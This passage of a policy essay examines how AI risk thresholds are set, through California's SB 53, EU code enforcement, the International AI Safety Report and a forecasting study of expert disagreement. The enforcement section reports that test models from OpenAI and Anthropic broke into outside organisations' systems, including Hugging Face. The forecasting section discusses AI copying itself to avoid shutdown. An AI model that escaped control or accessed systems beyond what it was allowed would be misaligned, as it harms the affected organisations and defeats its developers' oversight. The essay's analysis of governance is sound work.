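The harm must come from a single incident, according to a California Assembly analysis of the nearly final bill. The model must also have behaved in one of several listed ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and evading the control of its developer or user.

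This definition removes some of the choices that the EU code leaves to companies. A developer can't argue that an attack with 60 deaths is too small to count as a catastrophe, or measure severity in a unit that makes its model look safer. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, by contrast, starts at thousands of casualties.

The legislature had to make those choices itself. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set one limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries and the other at the same $1 billion. If the two limits represent equally serious harms, the earlier bill implied a value of about $10 million for each death or serious injury, and the final law implies about $20 million. Research on AI could not have shown which figure was right.

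The definition also excludes harm spread across several incidents. If 30 separate cyberattacks on hospitals killed 10 people each, the 300 deaths would not qualify, but a single attack that killed 51 would. Widespread damage to mental health or democratic processes is excluded too, unless it comes from a single incident that meets the other conditions. The EU code can cover such harms because it doesn't require anyone to count them.

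SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. Suppose two companies agree that their models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people. They could still disagree about whether that risk is "material". New York's RAISE Act, as then proposed, used a narrower standard, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 1 in 10,000 chance would almost certainly fail that standard, so how a law describes probability can matter as much as its casualty threshold.

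Companies also still decide how to manage the risks that meet the definition. Brookings explains that SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The EU code also has companies write their own frameworks, but it requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

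### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed any part of the code.

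Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they have followed the code. During the first year, it treated signatories that didn't fully follow the code as acting in good faith.

That year ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

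According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. A Commission spokesman quoted in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) said that more than 30 companies received requests. Some questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after launch.

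In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, whether these incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

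People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could probably make that case without deciding how much risk is acceptable, since OpenAI, for example, had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. It would be much harder to penalise a company that had tested its model well and followed every step of the code, but chosen a lenient risk tier.

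Even the easier case faces a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts doubted in October that the Act's duties cover incidents during testing. The code does cover development before launch, and both companies have signed it. But the Commission states that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so signing it may not settle whether those duties cover testing.

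The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter in November, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

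## Whether scientific consensus can settle the judgement

The EU code leaves each company to choose its own risk tiers. Companies would have much less choice if scientists agreed on how dangerous AI models are and on how much danger is acceptable. Since 2023, researchers have tried to establish what experts agree on and why some disagree sharply.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain asked for a shared scientific account of AI's capabilities and risks. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026.

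More than 30 people wrote the AI report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from charities and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers then decided which comments to accept. At the IPCC, the climate panel whose guidance Betz cited, government delegates instead approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Nobody had to vote for the AI report's conclusions, and according to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. Bengio and colleagues attribute only one belief to all the contributors, that the world needs open scientific discussion of AI.

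The report's firmest findings concern what has already happened. Criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards. Experts disagree more about the future. Some think people could lose control of AI so completely that humanity dies out, while others consider this implausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, these experts differ about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Economists similarly disagree about jobs. Some expect new work to replace the old, while others expect AI to do nearly every task more cheaply than people can.

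Bengio and colleagues also ask what level of risk is acceptable, but they don't answer. They write that thresholds are hard to set, especially for risks that affect society widely, and that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. They make no policy recommendations. They want governments to share a scientific foundation and then act on their own communities' values.

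Even so, the writers had to decide which risks to cover. The first edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models. The writers explain that other bodies cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible, but it means a government can't treat the report as a complete list of the harms that matter.

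Its findings can also go out of date quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they began to publish updates between editions. The 2026 edition, published in February, uses evidence from before December 2025, and its writers judged that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough to escape human control. Within months, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. One break-in falls far short of the loss of control that the report describes, but a regulator who relied only on the February edition would not have known about it.

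### A study of people who disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes the study. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics about AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts who were concerned about it.

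The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking online. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked for 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, by 2100.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
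| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Discussion hardly changed the two groups' forecasts, and many of the people who did change theirs gave other reasons for it. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

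The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

Most of the remaining gap came from different expectations about the longer term. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, and put more trust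 in theoretical arguments with many steps.

None of these is a disagreement about values. Informed people can disagree for a long time about facts that nobody can yet check, so a lasting dispute does not prove that values are the cause. The study also can't show how common such disputes are, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

Rosenberg (2025), the study's lead author, returned to the limits of the method in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*. In September 2025, researchers checked short-term forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament that the institute had run. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve.

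This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, which rested mainly on their record. It does not show that the higher estimates are right, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control. The Forecasting Research Institute left open how much accuracy about 2030 should count in favour of a forecast about 2100.

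The institute also contributed forecasts of AI's capabilities to the 2026 safety report. In Halstead and Righetti's study of computer worms, superforecasters expected dangerous hacking tools sooner than cybersecurity experts did. So superforecasters are not always the less worried group, and a panel's conclusions may depend on which kind of expert it includes for each question.

### Agreement on methods and evidence

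On the most optimistic view, experts could settle most disputes about risk by agreeing on methods and evidence. Uygun Tunç and Tunç come close to this view when they argue that evidence will eventually resolve most scientific disagreements. Several disputes over AI assessments support them. METR needed no moral argument to show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and companies that test a recruitment tool on 200 CVs could easily agree to report the same confidence limit.

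Ziosi and colleagues also want more consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI, and they help to show where it would make a difference. They sort open problems into three classes:

- **Missing consensus:** scientists or engineers have not agreed on an answer. For example, they disagree about how to give outside testers deep access to a model without exposing it to theft.
- **Conflict with established practice:** methods from older industries do not fit AI, or AI companies have departed from them.
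- **Poor implementation:** people seem to agree on what to do but do it badly or inconsistently.

Their sections on setting and applying criteria for acceptable risk contain five open problems, none of which they put in the first class. Three involve conflicts with established practice, including how to tie the criteria to actual harm instead of a model's capabilities. The other two are failures of implementation, such as companies' inconsistent use of their criteria.

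If this sorting is right, more scientific agreement would not be enough to fix how companies accept risk. But the sorting has no class for disagreements about values. The first class covers only scientific and technical consensus, so these disagreements end up in the other two. For instance, Ziosi and colleagues treat the problem of adding up different kinds of risk as a conflict with established practice, but established practice never determined how many privacy violations are as bad as one death. Ziosi and colleagues also present aviation as a model of consistency, but aircraft makers apply the same limit because the Federal Aviation Administration set one.

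Agreement on methods would settle many disputes about what a test found, which make up much of the argument over particular models. Someone would still have to choose which limit to compare the finding with.

### Agreed estimates and separate limits

A more modest view is that experts can agree on the size of a risk but should let others decide whether it is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues organised their report this way, and Jeffrey and Betz defended the same division in philosophy. Its main attraction is that people with different values can use the same estimate. Climate policy offers a precedent. Scientists estimated the effects of different amounts of warming, and governments negotiated the temperature goals in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

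The forecasters' figures show why the second decision is separate. Suppose, unrealistically, that the world had to choose between building advanced AI and giving it up for good. By the formula used earlier for releasing a model, building it makes sense only if a catastrophe would be less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as losing AI's benefits. That limit is 4 with the concerned group's 20% and about 830 with the sceptics' 0.12%. Someone who thinks extinction would be a million times as bad as losing the benefits would refuse on either estimate, while someone who thinks it would be 100 times as bad would have to decide which group to believe. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

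However, whether experts agree may depend on the question. The concerned group's final estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for severe harm within 1,000 years was only a third higher than theirs. Whoever chooses between these questions has to decide whether harm in 2500 matters as much as harm in 2050, and whether to count great misery as well as extinction.

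An organiser could also create a consensus by averaging the two groups' estimates, but the result would be a number that neither group believed. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, suggest a more careful way to produce estimates. Writing while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, they objected that it sorted systems mostly by area of use, and they proposed to borrow the IPCC's framework for describing risk. An assessor would build a realistic scenario and examine four things:

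1. **Hazard:** what could do the damage, such as a recruitment tool that misreads gaps in employment.
2. **Exposure:** who or what is in its way, such as 500,000 applicants a year.
3. **Vulnerability:** how badly it would affect them, which may be worse for people who have been out of work for years.
4. **Response:** what people do about it, such as having a recruiter check every rejection, which could reduce the risk or create new ones.

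The assessor would also consider what drives each of these and how the risk interacts with other risks, such as a recession. Two companies that used this framework could more easily see where they disagreed. For example, one might have assumed that recruiters read the rejections, and an inspector could check whether they do.

Novelli and colleagues add a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to weigh the values at stake. In a simplified version, the assessor grades each interference with a right or interest as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and divides one grade by the other. Suppose a strict rule would interfere moderately with a company's freedom to do business, and having no rule would interfere seriously with applicants' right to equal treatment. The ratio is 4/2, or 2, which favours the rule. If the assessor grades the harm to applicants as light instead,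 the ratio is 1/2, which favours the company.

The arithmetic is the same for everyone, but the grades are value judgements. A public body could publish its grades so that people could argue about them, which would be better than an unexplained verdict. But using the climate framework would not give AI researchers the level of agreement that climate scientists have. Climate scientists have long records of temperature and sea level, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for loss of control.

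### What happens while experts disagree

Few people object to "evidence-based" AI policy, but they disagree about what governments should do while evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, warned more sharply in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments waiting for the science to be settled may miss their chance to prevent the harm.

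These warnings support a third view, that waiting for consensus is a choice that favours one side. In the case of benzene, nine years passed between OSHA's first attempt at a stricter limit and the version it backed with estimates of the risk. Better evidence gave the rule a firmer basis, but in the meantime the law allowed employers to expose workers to ten times as much benzene as the stricter limit would have.

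Waiting is more of a problem with AI for two reasons. First, companies hold much of the evidence and keep a lot of it private, so a company that benefits from delay can also prolong it. Second, a careful study may take longer than the product lasts. Bengio and colleagues report mixed findings on how AI companions (chatbots that simulate personal relationships) affect mental health, and few studies follow users for long. If researchers followed teenagers for four years, the companion they studied would probably be obsolete by the end.

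Acting early also favours a side. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that an AI companion makes 1,000 teenagers a year seriously ill, and that it would take four years to find out. Leaving it on sale during that time means 1,200 expected illnesses. Withdrawing it means a 70% chance of taking a harmless product away from people who like it, some of whom may be lonely. The fact that waiting is a choice doesn't show which option to prefer, because if it did, anyone could get a product banned by imagining a terrible harm.

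Developers can take some guidance from how easily a mistake can be undone. Anthropic could apply extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could remove them later, but a company that lets anyone download a model can never recall it. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before such a release than before a temporary restriction, even if experts disagree about the danger. Doing so is still a value judgement, because temporary restrictions also cause losses that cannot be reversed.

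Governments can also choose measures that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reporting, which are useful whichever group of experts turns out to be right. Ziosi and colleagues mention another approach, Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures, rather than agreeing on one forecast, and look for an option that does tolerably well in most. A rule that worked acceptably under both the sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts would not need a consensus between them, though someone would have to decide what counts as acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method is largely untested for advanced AI.

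### Who the experts are

Agreement among experts is good evidence when they have reached it independently. It is much weaker when they share teachers, employers or assumptions. If *n* experts are equally accurate and each one's error has a correlation of *ρ* with every other's, averaging their estimates is only as reliable as averaging

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

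Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The two bodies' similar warnings about waiting for evidence are therefore not independent findings. The British government commissioned the safety report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues list China, India and the EU among those that nominated advisers, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

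However, the contributors selected included both Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for doubting such warnings. The report also records such disagreement openly. Members of the UN panel come from every region and serve independently of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

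The forecasting study gives more direct reason for concern. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped find the concerned experts. Others came through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worried about AI. This was reasonable for a study that needed worried people, but it would be a poor way to measure what experts in general think. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, since peers may have noticed something new, but it also allows a whole group to change its view without any new evidence.

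Shared values are harder to detect than shared contacts. Suppose 95 of 100 safety engineers agree that a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of a disaster is too high. They may all have learned the same limit on acceptable risk in their profession. A panel of economists given the same estimate might accept the risk for faster growth. If the two panels agree on the probability but disagree on whether to accept it, the choice of panel determines the answer. Organisers can at least expose the problem by asking experts about the estimate and the limit separately, and by recruiting some who expect to disagree.

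### Limits set by the public

If experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear, the public or its representatives could decide. Orwat and colleagues hold this view, partly because they regard protecting fundamental rights as mainly the state's duty. They want political as well as scientific debate about limits on risk.

Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input into these limits, such as panels representing different groups. They also say that affected members of the public should help work out how criteria for acceptable risk relate to harm. But they find that developers and regulators lack systematic ways of involving such people, or seldom use the ones they have. Critics of a related idea, training AI to reflect several sets of values, call it "pluralism washing" when it leaves existing power unchanged. A company could face the same criticism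 if it consulted 1,000 people and then chose its own limit.

The public could help set a general limit on risk even though most people know little about AI, because they would not need to assess particular models. A randomly chosen assembly could hear the experts' range of estimates and propose a limit, a legislature could adopt or amend it, and a regulator could apply it. California's legislature did not need a scientific consensus to define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

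The experts who brief such an assembly would still influence it. In a country of 70 million people, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person means 7,000 expected deaths a year. The two figures describe the same risk, but the second sounds much worse. Members should therefore hear both, preferably from experts who disagree with each other.

A majority may also accept a risk that falls mainly on other people. Voters might allow a recruitment tool that saves employers money but wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Democratic decisions about risk therefore need limits. Orwat and colleagues contrast regulation that depends on the level of risk with rules based on rights, which apply whatever that level is. Courts that enforce such rules can overrule a majority.

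National decisions work best for harms that stay within a country. A country with few doctors might reasonably accept a medical chatbot that a country with many would reject, and each could accept the result. But if someone used a model to start a pandemic, the disease would spread beyond the country that had approved the model. People elsewhere would bear the risk without having had a say in the approval, and most of their governments would struggle to check the risk estimate. The UN panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.
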